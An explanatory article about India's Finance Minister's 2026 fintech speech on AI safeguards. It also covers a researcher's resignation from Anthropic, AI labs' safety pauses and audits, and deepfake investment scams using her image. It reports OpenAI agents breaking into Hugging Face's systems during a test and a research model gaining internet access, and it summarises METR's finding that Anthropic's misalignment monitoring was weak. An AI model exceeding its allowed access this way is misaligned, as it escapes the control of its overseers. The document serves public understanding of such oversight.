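# Nirmala Sitharaman's speech on AI safeguards at the Global Fintech Fest 2026

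## The speech and its setting

On 11 September 2026, India's Finance Minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, told a financial technology conference in Mumbai that artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up finance but also fraud, cyberattacks and manipulation. She said that people and institutions must remain responsible for what AI does, and asked who in the AI industry would show that safeguards are keeping pace.

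Sitharaman has been finance minister since 2019. She is also minister for corporate affairs, which covers company law and competition policy. She spoke at the Global Fintech Fest (GFF), a yearly conference for India's financial technology ("fintech") industry. It is attended by payment app companies, online lenders, banks, their software suppliers and regulators.

### The conference

PIB's *7th Global Fintech Fest 2026* (2026), a background note from the government's Press Information Bureau, dates the first fest to 2020 and the seventh to 8–11 September 2026. Its organisers are the Payments Council of India, the Fintech Convergence Council and the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's system for instant payments between bank accounts. The central bank, the securities regulator and the finance ministry's Department of Financial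 Services officially support the event, so a minister who speaks there about regulation is addressing regulators as well as the companies they regulate.

The theme for 2026, "Potential to Impact", covered agentic AI, tokenisation and quantum technology. Agentic AI carries out tasks in several steps, such as making a payment, with little human direction. Tokenisation turns a claim on an asset, such as a bond, into a digital unit that software can split and transfer. Quantum technology was included for its uses in computation and security, including encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

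Before the fest, Deccan Chronicle's *PM Modi to inaugurate Global Fintech Fest 2026 in Mumbai* (2026) reported that the organisers expected more than 100,000 visits, 5,000 companies and 700 speakers. Sitharaman said around 8,000 organisations were present. IANS's *Young India has moved beyond cynicism, building tomorrow’s enterprises* (2026) reported her breakdown of participants as 43 per cent technology businesses, 25 per cent financial institutions, 20 per cent fintech firms and 12 per cent support services. Technology businesses therefore outnumbered financial institutions at the event where she discussed what banks should ask about their AI.

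India's payment volumes lend some weight to a warning about speed. PIB reports that UPI carried 24.5 billion payments in August 2026 and accounts for nearly half of the world's real-time payments. The monthly total works out to about 9,000 payments a second. A faulty or hostile program acting at even a small fraction of that rate can do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

Sitharaman spoke on the last day, after several officials had covered parts of her subject. Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the fest on 8 September and asked the industry to set itself common tasks, including strong cybersecurity, ethical standards for data protection and an index of consumer protection in fintech, according to his official website, PMIndia (2026). On 10 September Sanjay Malhotra, the governor of the central bank, described the risks of adopting AI. Deccan Chronicle's *Treat Data As Fiduciary Responsibility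 RBI Gov Tells Fintechs* (2026) lists risks including opacity, bias, exclusion, cybersecurity, data privacy, "concentration and herding" (many firms relying on the same few systems and so acting alike) and the erosion of human judgement. Tuhin Kanta Pandey, who chairs the securities regulator, also urged responsible use of agentic AI that day, as News On AIR's *Connectivity and trust importanct for digital finance to grow, says Jyotiraditya Scindia* (2026) reported.

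### The regulators and the minister's power over them

Four Indian bodies matter for what follows:

- The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) is the central bank, and it also regulates banks, other lenders and payments.
- The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) regulates the stock and bond markets.
- The Financial Stability and Development Council (FSDC), which the Finance Minister chairs, is where the financial regulators meet.
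- CERT-In is the government's agency for responding to cyber incidents.

A finance minister's power over these bodies is mostly indirect. The Reserve Bank of India Act of 1934 lets the central government give the RBI directions it considers necessary in the public interest, after consulting the governor. Governments have been very reluctant to use that clause. When the finance ministry opened consultations under it in 2018, during a dispute over lending rules and the RBI's reserves, a public row followed, and Governor Urjit Patel resigned that December, citing personal reasons. The 1992 Act that gave SEBI its legal powers required it to follow the government's written directions on policy, and let the government decide what counts as policy. The government also appoints the heads of both regulators and can introduce bills in Parliament.

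Much of Sitharaman's speech on 11 September was exhortation, because her power to regulate AI is limited. She cannot on her own issue binding AI rules to private banks or brokers, since the RBI and SEBI make those rules under their own statutes. She has more influence over state-owned banks, where the government is the majority shareholder. She chairs the FSDC but cannot issue orders through it, because the council was created by a government decision, not a statute. The electronics ministry, under a different minister, is responsible for CERT-In and the data protection law. She also has no direct authority over frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which build the most capable models.

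### What she said

The government does not seem to have published a text of Sitharaman's speech, and PIB's note on the fest came out three days before she spoke. Modi's address has an official account, and the RBI (2026) has posted a deputy governor's speech of 9 September. The evidence for Sitharaman's words is reports by newspapers and news agencies, which agree on most of what she said.

Sitharaman's central image was the familiar "double-edged sword". Prokerala's *FM Sitharaman urges RBI to 'sharpen capability' of digital Rupee platform* (2026), carried from the agency IANS, describes AI as helping both to "detect and perpetrate fraud". Business Standard's *FM calls for AI safeguards to keep pace with rapid technology evolution* (2026), the fullest report, adds that AI lets attackers automate larger and more sophisticated cyberattacks. A model that has learned what ordinary payments look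 like can flag unusual ones, but a thief can use the same knowledge to make a fraudulent payment look ordinary. A language model that drafts a bank's letters to customers can also draft fake ones. Since both sides have the same tool, the outcome depends on who improves faster. Sitharaman framed the problem in this way, saying that technology could help repair the weaknesses it creates, provided that safeguards change as quickly as the risks do.

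She named three kinds of harm: fraud, cyberattacks and manipulation. The first two, along with other failures, could spread at unprecedented speed, according to The Hitavada's *Nirmala urges AI guardrails, industry platform as technology goes global* (2026). On manipulation, IANS reports her saying that technology can now influence societies and even election results. It also reports a warning that "rogue operators and agentic groups" could attack entire national systems. The report does not specify whether an agentic group is people using AI agents or a set of agents acting together, a difference that matters a good deal for defending against one.

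Sitharaman's sharpest remarks concerned the companies that build AI. She cited a researcher who had just resigned from a leading laboratory with a public warning about the race to superintelligence, and asked whether people should look closely at the warning or assume it was overstated. She said she was raising it for the sake of institutional accountability, not to cause alarm. She asked, "Who from the global AI industry will stand up and reassure the public?" She also asked who would demonstrate that safeguards were keeping up, and where the industry was making a collective effort to give credible and transparent answers.

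She added that without safeguards that arrive quickly and update continuously, society at large has to answer the question of AI going rogue, and she called this "an unsustainable distribution of risk". The argument comes naturally to a finance minister because bank regulation rests on it. A bank's owners keep the profits of a risky bet, while depositors and taxpayers carry part of the loss if it goes wrong, so the state makes the owners put up their own capital and submit to inspection. Applied to AI, the argument holds even if the researcher's fears are wrong, provided that the companies making the decisions would bear only a small part of the damage if those fears came true. But the argument doesn't include a remedy. Capital rules work because a supervisor can estimate a bank's possible losses and has the power to close the bank. No supervisor in India can do the same with a frontier AI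 company, and in the press reports Sitharaman does not propose one.

On finance, she rejected both blocking innovation out of fear and letting speed override safety, and called for "built-in checks, human oversight, and circuit breakers that protect the system". A built-in check works inside the software, for example by holding a payment to an account the customer has never paid before until the customer confirms it. Human oversight means that someone can see what the system is doing and has the authority to overrule it. A circuit breaker halts activity automatically when it crosses a set limit. Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers for decades to stop trading when the index moves by a given percentage, a limit that is easy to choose.

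Choosing a limit is harder for AI, and the reports do not show Sitharaman discussing how to do it. A bank could cap the number or value of payments that an AI agent makes in an hour, which would work much like a circuit breaker on an exchange. But a model that decides who gets a loan may go wrong for months without any sudden change that would trip a circuit breaker, until defaults or complaints come in. A circuit breaker is of little use for such a model, so the bank has to rely on checks before the model goes live and on people who keep reviewing its results.

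Most reports quote Sitharaman's conclusion that "AI may assist judgement, but responsibility must remain human and institutional." If responsibility were only human, a bank could dismiss the clerk who approved a bad recommendation and carry on as before. With only institutional responsibility, the bank might pay a fine while its staff had no reason to look closely at the next recommendation. The Hitavada also reports a rule that the more harm a decision made with AI can do to a person, the stronger that person's right to an explanation, a review and an appeal must be. A person who gets an irrelevant advertisement needs none of these, but a person whose account the bank has frozen because a model misclassified her as a criminal needs all three quickly.

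Sitharaman also told regulators, boards and senior managers not to leave the governance of AI to their technology teams. They should know where their firm uses AI, which decisions it affects, what data it uses and what would happen if it failed. A board that doesn't know where AI is used has little chance of answering the other three questions. Listing every decision that a model affects can take real work, because banks now get much of their AI inside products they buy, such as call-centre packages or screening services for new customers.

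Sitharaman said that higher-risk uses of AI must get more scrutiny, both before deployment and for as long as they stay in service. Ongoing scrutiny is the more demanding requirement, because a model's performance can deteriorate as customers and criminals change their habits, even if no one alters the model. None of the reports mention her defining the higher-risk uses or saying who would decide. Leaving these points open is a minor fault in a speech, but a rule would have to settle them.

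Business Standard reports that Sitharaman also warned that institutions relying entirely on old systems could become less capable, lose ground to competitors or eventually fade out. AI can be used both to detect fraud and to commit it, so thieves can still use it against a bank that declines to use it for detection.

Sitharaman asked that financial regulators, competition authorities, data protection authorities and cybersecurity agencies each understand their responsibilities and have a reliable way to coordinate. She also asked that no activity escape supervision because it falls between two sectors, or because a technology platform delivers it instead of a conventional bank. Her portfolios cover the financial regulators and competition policy, while the electronics ministry handles data protection and cyber incidents, so part of the coordination she asked for would have to start between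 ministers.

Sitharaman said that she had talked with the RBI about "soft-touch regulation" that would address the new risks without holding back innovation. She also welcomed the RBI's recognition of the Unified FinTech Forum as a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that sets and enforces standards for its members. Her support for soft-touch regulation is in some tension with the rest of the speech. Soft-touch rules usually fix an outcome and let firms decide how to reach it, which suits a fast-moving technology because the regulator doesn't have to keep up with every new model. Scrutiny before deployment, however, means that someone can block a product before it reaches customers. The two are compatible if that scrutiny is reserved for serious uses. This may well be what she meant, given what she said about higher-risk uses, but the reports do not connect the two remarks.

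### The digital rupee and tax

Sitharaman also raised two subjects that had less to do with AI. She urged the RBI to "sharpen capability with digital rupee" and to strengthen both the wholesale form, for dealings between financial institutions, and the retail form, for the public. The digital rupee is a central bank digital currency, meaning electronic money that the RBI itself issues, whereas UPI moves deposits between commercial banks.

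Her reason for the push was a recent trial, India's first tokenised corporate bond. According to *Sitharaman Urges RBI To Sharpen Digital Rupee Capabilities Amid Tokenisation Push* (2026), an agency report run by Deccan Chronicle, she said the bond had shown why the digital currency matters for moving the asset and the money at the same moment. In an ordinary bond sale, the bond and the payment move through separate systems, and if one arrives first, whoever sent it could lose out if the other party fails. When both are digital tokens, software can remove this risk by making the two transfers conditional on each other, so that either both happen or neither does. But immediate, final settlement also leaves no time to catch a mistaken or fraudulent order, so the call for a faster digital rupee makes the call for circuit breakers more pressing. The reports do not show her making this connection.

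Her remarks on tax came at the end of a passage about companies that work across borders. AI, fintech and digital platforms operate internationally, she said, while the laws on data, licensing, cybersecurity, tax and consumer protection remain largely national. She suggested that Indian technology firms consider a common industry platform to represent them abroad. She also said technology companies must pay tax where they make their profits: "It cannot be that a company pays in one place and nowhere else." The Hitavada places this directly after her advice to Indian firms expanding overseas, and the principle would apply to them too, though many readers will take it as aimed at American technology groups. She proposed no measure to put it into effect. India had abolished one such measure, the equalisation levy on what foreign companies earned from online advertising, from April 2025.

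### Where the press reports differ

On three points the accounts part company, or else agree on something odd.

Press reports differ in how they identify the laboratory. The Hitavada writes that Sitharaman referred to an Anthropic researcher. Business Standard, which quotes far more of this passage, mentions only a researcher at one of the world's leading AI laboratories. Neither paper puts the company's name in quotation marks. It is more likely that she did not name Anthropic and that The Hitavada or its agency added the name, since the case was in the news and easy to identify. Whether she named the company slightly affects how the speech comes across, because singling out one company would be an accusation of sorts, whereas the questions she went on to ask were for the whole industry.

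The space given to elections varies much more. *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman Warns of AI Influencing Elections* (Syed, 2026) puts the subject in its headline, and its summary covers topics from cyberattacks to the manipulation of public opinion. *AI ഇരുതലമൂർച്ചയുള്ള വാൾ* (Rajesh, 2026), a report for the Malayalam daily Mathrubhumi, has a headline to the effect that AI could overturn even an election result. *Global Fintech Fest में बोलीं Nirmala Sitharaman* (2026), from the Hindi site Prabhasakshi, leads with a threat to democracy and the financial system. It summarises her as saying that fine-grained use of AI and large language models (systems trained on text that can write, converse and produce computer code) can sway public opinion and democratic processes. One IANS report gives the matter half a sentence, while The Hitavada and the IANS report on Prokerala omit it.

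Sitharaman almost certainly said something about elections, since so many outlets reported it, but it is hard to be sure how much. IANS paraphrases her without quoting, and even a passing remark on elections from a senior politician will make a headline. The long quotations in the press are all about safeguards, accountability and the AI industry.

Other newspapers emphasized different parts of the speech. Raj (2026), in *Nirmala Sitharaman AI double-edged sword* for Business Standard's Hindi edition, focused on the danger of AI getting out of control without safeguards. *मुंबई* (2026), in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, described the speech as the fest's closing address and led with the industry platform. Someone who read only one of these reports could think the speech was about democracy or export promotion.

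Sitharaman said that the choice is not between adopting AI and avoiding it. Business Standard then quotes her as saying, "The real choice is between responsible adoption and well-managed adoption." This makes no sense as a contrast, because the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. The second should presumably have been "poorly managed adoption" or something similar. The Hitavada paraphrases the same contrast, so either she said it that way or both papers worked from a common text that contained the error. Her point is still clear from the surrounding sentences, which explain that institutions should work out where AI is useful, where it creates serious risk and what safeguards each use needs.

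### The speech of October 2025

Sitharaman had addressed the same event eleven months earlier, on 7 October 2025, when its theme was already AI. The organisers claim attendance of more than 100,000 for that edition in their report on Global Fintech Fest 2025. She also warned about AI in the earlier speech, but the danger she described then was fraud. According to NewsDrum's *FM Sitharaman asks fintechs to strengthen risk management to check AI misuse* (2025), she told the audience that she had seen several deepfake videos (realistic fakes made with AI) of herself online. She said the new generation of fraud was about "hacking trust" and no longer about breaching firewalls, as criminals were mimicking voices, cloning identities and making lifelike videos. OrissaPost's *Finance Minister Sitharaman warns of AI deepfakes targeting citizens* (2025) adds that she found it heartening to see SEBI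 and the NPCI act against impostors who target investors.

She also complained in 2025 about the "weaponising" of technology. Her concern extended beyond criminals to who controls a technology and how they might use it against others. DT Next's *Sitharaman flags weaponisation of tech, bats for using it for global good* describes her as disappointed at what was happening at the global level. The Week's *GIFT City launches real-time foreign currency settlement system* (2025) reports that she reminded her listeners that nobody can truly master technology, and spoke of those who have obtained proprietary rights over some of it.

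The rest of the 2025 speech was optimistic. Sitharaman said India could be a laboratory for AI products, rooted in Indian languages, and a "torchbearer for the Global South". She said responsible regulation does not hold back progress, and compared it to a seat belt that makes it safe to accelerate. She asked fintech firms to attend to risk management as well as revenue, products and profit.

In 2025 Sitharaman described AI as a tool that criminals could misuse, and called for better defences against them. In 2026 she was still concerned about misuse, but she also warned that an AI system may fail or "go rogue" with no criminal involved, and that a failure may spread through the whole financial system. She had asked fintech firms to manage their risks in the earlier speech, and now she also had questions for company boards, regulators, and foreign AI companies that are not obliged to answer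 her. Reports of the 2025 speech do not mention her detailed 2026 demands for review and appeal, continued scrutiny after deployment, and coordination between authorities.

Her view of regulation has changed less. In September 2025, a few weeks before the earlier fest, she said that if technology is sprinting, regulation should sprint too, and asked for a soft-touch approach that would not wipe out the technology, as Chitravanshi and Saha reported in *In AI world, regulation must keep pace with tech*. She repeated both points in the 2026 speech.

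Earlier statements had also partly prepared for the change in her account of the danger. Outlook Money's *Amid Mythos concerns FM asks financial sector to be exceptionally vigilant* covered remarks she made earlier in 2026, amid concern over Anthropic's Mythos model, asking the sector to be exceptionally vigilant about cybersecurity. IANS's *CEA Nageswaran urges proactive AI safeguards in financial sector amid rising adoption* (2026) reports that in August the government's Chief Economic Adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, called for a proactive approach to the safety and security of AI in finance. Worry about AI in finance was therefore an established theme in the ministry by September, but her direct challenge to the AI industry looks new.

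### Announcements and first reactions

The fuller reports record no bill, deadline, budget or new power. She praised the recognition of the Unified FinTech Forum, but that was the RBI's decision. She left the industry platform for companies to consider, and on the digital rupee she encouraged the central bank, which runs the project. In 2025, by contrast, she launched a system at the GIFT City financial centre in Gujarat for settling foreign currency payments within India in real time or close to it.

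Her officials and regulators were saying compatible things. On the day of her speech, RBI deputy governor Shirish Chandra Murmu argued that Indian digital finance had moved beyond expanding access and reaching scale. According to the summary in IANS's *India's fintech growth must be matched by resilience and accountability* (2026), he said trust, resilience, customer protection and accountability now had to come first. Murmu can do more to advance these priorities than the minister can, at least for banks and payment companies, because the RBI writes their rules.

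The first coverage was straight reporting, with little praise or criticism. The Hitavada and the two IANS reports of her speech quote no response from an opposition politician, a bank or an independent researcher, and no reply from an AI company to the question of who would stand up and reassure the public.

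## A researcher's resignation and the question to AI companies

The researcher Sitharaman cited was Jacob Coxon, aged 27, who resigned from Anthropic in the week of the fest and announced it in seven posts on X. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. Most accounts date the posts to Tuesday 8 September, three days before she spoke, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) dates them to Monday. By Wednesday the announcement had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

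### What Coxon alleged and proposed

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that neither was acting responsibly. He said both were racing to build self-improving superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities). In his account, many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes but think that no rival will behave responsibly, so they must build superintelligence first. The Pioneer's *Anthropic researcher quits, says AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he called this a "hubristic gamble".

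He also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives admit this fear in private but use milder words with the press. The Hitavada, summarising Sitharaman's speech, reported that he feared such AI "will end up killing humans", which is stronger than what he wrote.

Coxon wanted the AI companies to coordinate. He thought this had become more feasible since July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. He wrote that preventing a global race might also take costly steps, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Such a ban would leave existing models in service, including those that banks already use. According to *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, he believes that no company can responsibly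 build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

His job gave him a close view of how fast models were improving, but he was not a safety specialist, and his time at Anthropic was short. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog, says both that he joined in July and that he stayed four months, which cannot both be right. Either way, his criticism of OpenAI rests on much longer experience than his criticism of Anthropic.

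### What his colleagues confirmed

Other researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings, but this time people who still worked at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger leads its work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. He wrote that he and his colleagues "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports. He said Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He called the risk from current models "low", though, according to the AFP report.

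Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to oversee AI, replied in a personal capacity. He wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees are more concerned. He said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. According to Nolan, he also said that nobody yet knows how to align AI reliably, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

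The replies are good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs accurately, but weaker evidence that the beliefs are true, because people in one company see much the same data and influence one another. Nobody can check Hubinger's figure against past cases, the way a bank checks an estimate of loan defaults against thousands of past loans.

Nolan compares his figure with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, but a 10 per cent chance that losing control of AI would do so. The second number should not be higher, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the answers evidently depended on the wording of the question. Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" therefore shows that he is seriously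 worried, but the exact number means little. Still, even if his estimate is ten times too high, a 1 per cent risk is far larger than regulators accept from a nuclear plant.

### The argument about who bears the risk

Sitharaman used the resignation to argue that the public carries a risk that belongs to the companies. Set out in full, with the steps she left unspoken, the argument runs:

1. AI companies choose to build systems that could do grave harm.
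2. Safeguards are improving more slowly than the systems.
3. If a system fails badly, most of the damage falls on people outside the companies.
4. Those people had no say in the choice.
5. Society therefore bears a risk it did not choose, and the companies owe it better safeguards or proof that the present ones are enough.

Companies choose to build these systems, but they do so with funding from investors and a welcome from governments, including India's. For example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

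Much of the evidence that safeguards lag comes from the companies' own people. The day after Sitharaman spoke, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. He was chief executive of a company preparing to sell shares to the public, which might have given him a reason to say that all was well. However, Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic say more powerful models follow users' intentions better most of the time, although the consequences can be more severe when they do not. Expected damage depends on both how often models misbehave and how severe the consequences are, so if a new model misbehaves half as often but does three times as much damage each time, the expected damage goes up by half.

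If Coxon's worst fear came true, AI executives would die along with everyone else. The complaint against them is that they are risking other people's lives as well as their own, while they and their shareholders would receive an outsized share of the gains. The comparison with bank owners fits better for smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a payment system, because shareholders can lose only what they invested.

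Sitharaman's strongest claim, at least as it applies to Indians, is that the public did not choose the risk. American voters elect a Congress that could regulate Anthropic and OpenAI. India's Parliament could restrict the use of the companies' models in India, but this would not protect anyone there from a dangerous system running in an American data centre.

Her argument leaves out AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, Indian patients would gain a great deal from a technology they had no part in choosing, which weakens the charge of unfairness. But the demand for proof largely stands, because governments make manufacturers test new medicines even though patients gain from those too.

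The word "unsustainable" is also stronger than the argument supports, since an unfair distribution of risk can last a long time. People have put up with air pollution for generations because they lacked the power to stop it.

### The case that the warnings are overstated

Donald Trump, the US president, brushed aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction, according to a Business Standard headline on the day of Sitharaman's speech. Others have given reasons to doubt such warnings. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was only months from runaway self-improvement. Three years later that had not happened, which is a good reason to distrust the dates insiders predict. Newport has long been sceptical of such forecasts.

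It is a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, since a forecast can get the date wrong and still be right about the direction. Amodei wrote in September that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its next generation.

Axios reports that some critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them over smaller rivals. Coxon answered that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This is a fair defence of Coxon, but it does not cover the colleagues who stayed. Axios also concedes that warnings this vague are "impossible to validate or appraise", though its reporters had spoken to dozens of insiders who sounded increasingly frightened. The difficulty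 of checking such warnings is a good argument for outside inspection, whether or not the critics are right.

### Why the companies continue

Amodei justifies continuing by arguing that if careful companies do not build the technology, humanity will lose its benefits or authoritarian governments will get it first. Anthropic has instead tried to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that others compete with it on safety. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models, arguing that halting would let less cautious rivals dominate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's essay, Downes (2026) reports Anthropic's view that one laboratory pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

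The argument is reasonable, but every company in the race can make it. If each continues because the others would, none will stop, however dangerous the work becomes. Coxon and Amodei both see this problem and want coordination to solve it, but they disagree about what to do in the meantime. Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that slowing down "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

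Some people wanted coordination before either of them wrote. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to suspend AI development until the United States has a federal regulator for it. The country has no federal law regulating AI models yet, so most of the safeguards that companies have announced since the speech are promises.

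### Anthropic's outside evaluators and METR's review

Amodei's essay addresses Sitharaman's question of who would demonstrate that safeguards are keeping pace, though it was not a reply to her. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees'. They would check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. He also proposed common standards among companies in democratic countries, followed later by coordination with authoritarian governments.

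Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes station inside banks, which suits a finance minister's question. But bank supervisors work for the state, which can fine a bank or restrict its business, while Anthropic's evaluators are there at the company's invitation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. Amodei has since proposed five principles for legislation, which include embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

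METR, an American non-profit that Amodei named as a possible evaluator, has already reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. In that report, Anthropic said that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. METR published its assessment on 20 October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

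This is the most informative answer so far to Sitharaman's question, but it is not reassuring. If the risk is low because the models are limited, it may not stay low as they improve unless the safeguards improve too. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and they led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An Indian regulator with only the public report would have had too favourable a picture. India had no announced role in the review.

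### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

Before the speech, OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, on its latest models for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company's post of 18 August, cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI was about to release, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. By 28 August, Nolan reports, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

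OpenAI ordered a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This pause covered both training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. In the same period, OpenAI scrapped the release of a new model over safety concerns (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Because these steps cost money, they are better evidence of the company's intentions than a statement would be. They also show that a leading company can pause for a week or two without losing its place, but not what would happen if it paused for a year.

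OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This system resembles the circuit breakers Sitharaman asked for, although a person has to trigger it. Thirty-five seconds is a long time in payments, as UPI handled an average of about 300,000 transactions in that time in August.

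OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear industries have long relied on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI, because new abilities emerge as models grow. In Britain's nuclear industry, the operator writes the case and a public regulator decides whether to accept it. OpenAI has no such regulator and decides for itself whether its case is good enough. It seems to recognise this gap, since its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release and to support independent assessments. OpenAI has not announced any role for India in checking its pauses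 or safety cases.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, less than three weeks after Trump dismissed the warnings, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with him called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors a month before there is a common standard to audit against.

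The companies will choose their auditors, an old problem in finance that India knows well. In 2009 the founder of Satyam, a large Indian software company, admitted that about a billion dollars of cash in its accounts did not exist, although a well-known firm had audited them. India later created a public authority to oversee auditors, under the corporate affairs ministry that Sitharaman also heads. An auditor of AI would need similar oversight before its findings could reassure the public she spoke for. Because the accord is voluntary, a company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law.

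India is not a party to the accord. *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that experts want stronger testing and accountability within India, which has its own AI Safety Institute. Better domestic testing would help with models that companies offer to Indian customers, but it would not let India examine the unreleased models inside American laboratories, which worried Coxon and his colleagues most.

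## Payment fraud in India

Criminals had been using fake videos of Sitharaman to steal money for more than a year before her speech. *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Falsely Endorse Investment Scam Using Indian Finance Minister's Image* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, records that PIB identified such videos in August 2025 as scams made with AI editing tools. Her own case is a good first test of her claim that AI helps both to commit fraud and to detect it.

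### Videos of the minister

In the videos, Sitharaman appears to endorse an investment scheme. Storyboard18's *Deepfake Danger* (2025) describes several that circulated on Facebook in August 2025. One promised ₹1 million a month on an investment of ₹22,000, and another promoted a "QuantumAI" platform that guaranteed ₹2 million a month. Outlook Money's *PIB Fact Check Flags Fake AI Video Of Nirmala Sitharaman* covers another Facebook advertisement, which promised up to ₹550,000 a week on ₹22,000. DuckDuckGoose, a company that sells deepfake detection, counts at least six PIB warnings about new versions between January and July 2026. The entry price was always ₹22,000, which suggests that a single group made the videos or that their makers shared a script.

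Press reports, mostly drawing on complaints to the police, describe people who lost money after seeing one of these videos:

- A man of 76 in Belagavi, Karnataka, lost ₹790,000 after coming across a video on YouTube in November 2025, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Deepfake Video Of Nirmala Sitharaman Used To Dupe A Man*.
- A retired army captain of 82 in Nagpur lost ₹1.23 million in several transfers, according to Sharma (2026), in *Fake AI Video Of Union FM Nirmala Sitharaman*.
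- A widow of 75 in Hyderabad lost ₹1.09 million, as ETV Bharat (2026) reported.
- A woman of 56, also in Hyderabad, lost ₹7.18 million after seeing a Facebook advertisement in May 2026. Her case is in a database kept by Resemble AI, which also sells deepfake detection.
- A lawyer of 80 near Bengaluru lost a little over ₹40,000, according to Fact Crescendo's *How Deepfake Investment Scams Are Trapping Victims Online*.

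Most of these losses are many times the advertised ₹22,000. The Belagavi man lost about 36 times that amount, and the younger Hyderabad woman more than 300 times. The reports mention AI only at the first step, the video that drew the initial payment. The fraudsters used older methods to get the rest. In the younger woman's case, the advertisement led to a fake trading website. Callers and a Telegram group then guided her through further deposits while the site displayed invented profits, and when she tried to withdraw them, the fraudsters demanded "processing fees". In frauds of this type, the money goes to a mule account, a bank account that receives stolen money and passes it on, often through several more accounts before the victim complains.

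Four of the five victims were 75 or older. Newspapers may prefer to report such cases, but official data also show that older people lose more. ANI's *Cyber Fraud* (2026) reports that 103,488 senior citizens complained of losing ₹40 billion in 2025, which is about ₹387,000 each. The average loss for women of all ages was about ₹81,000.

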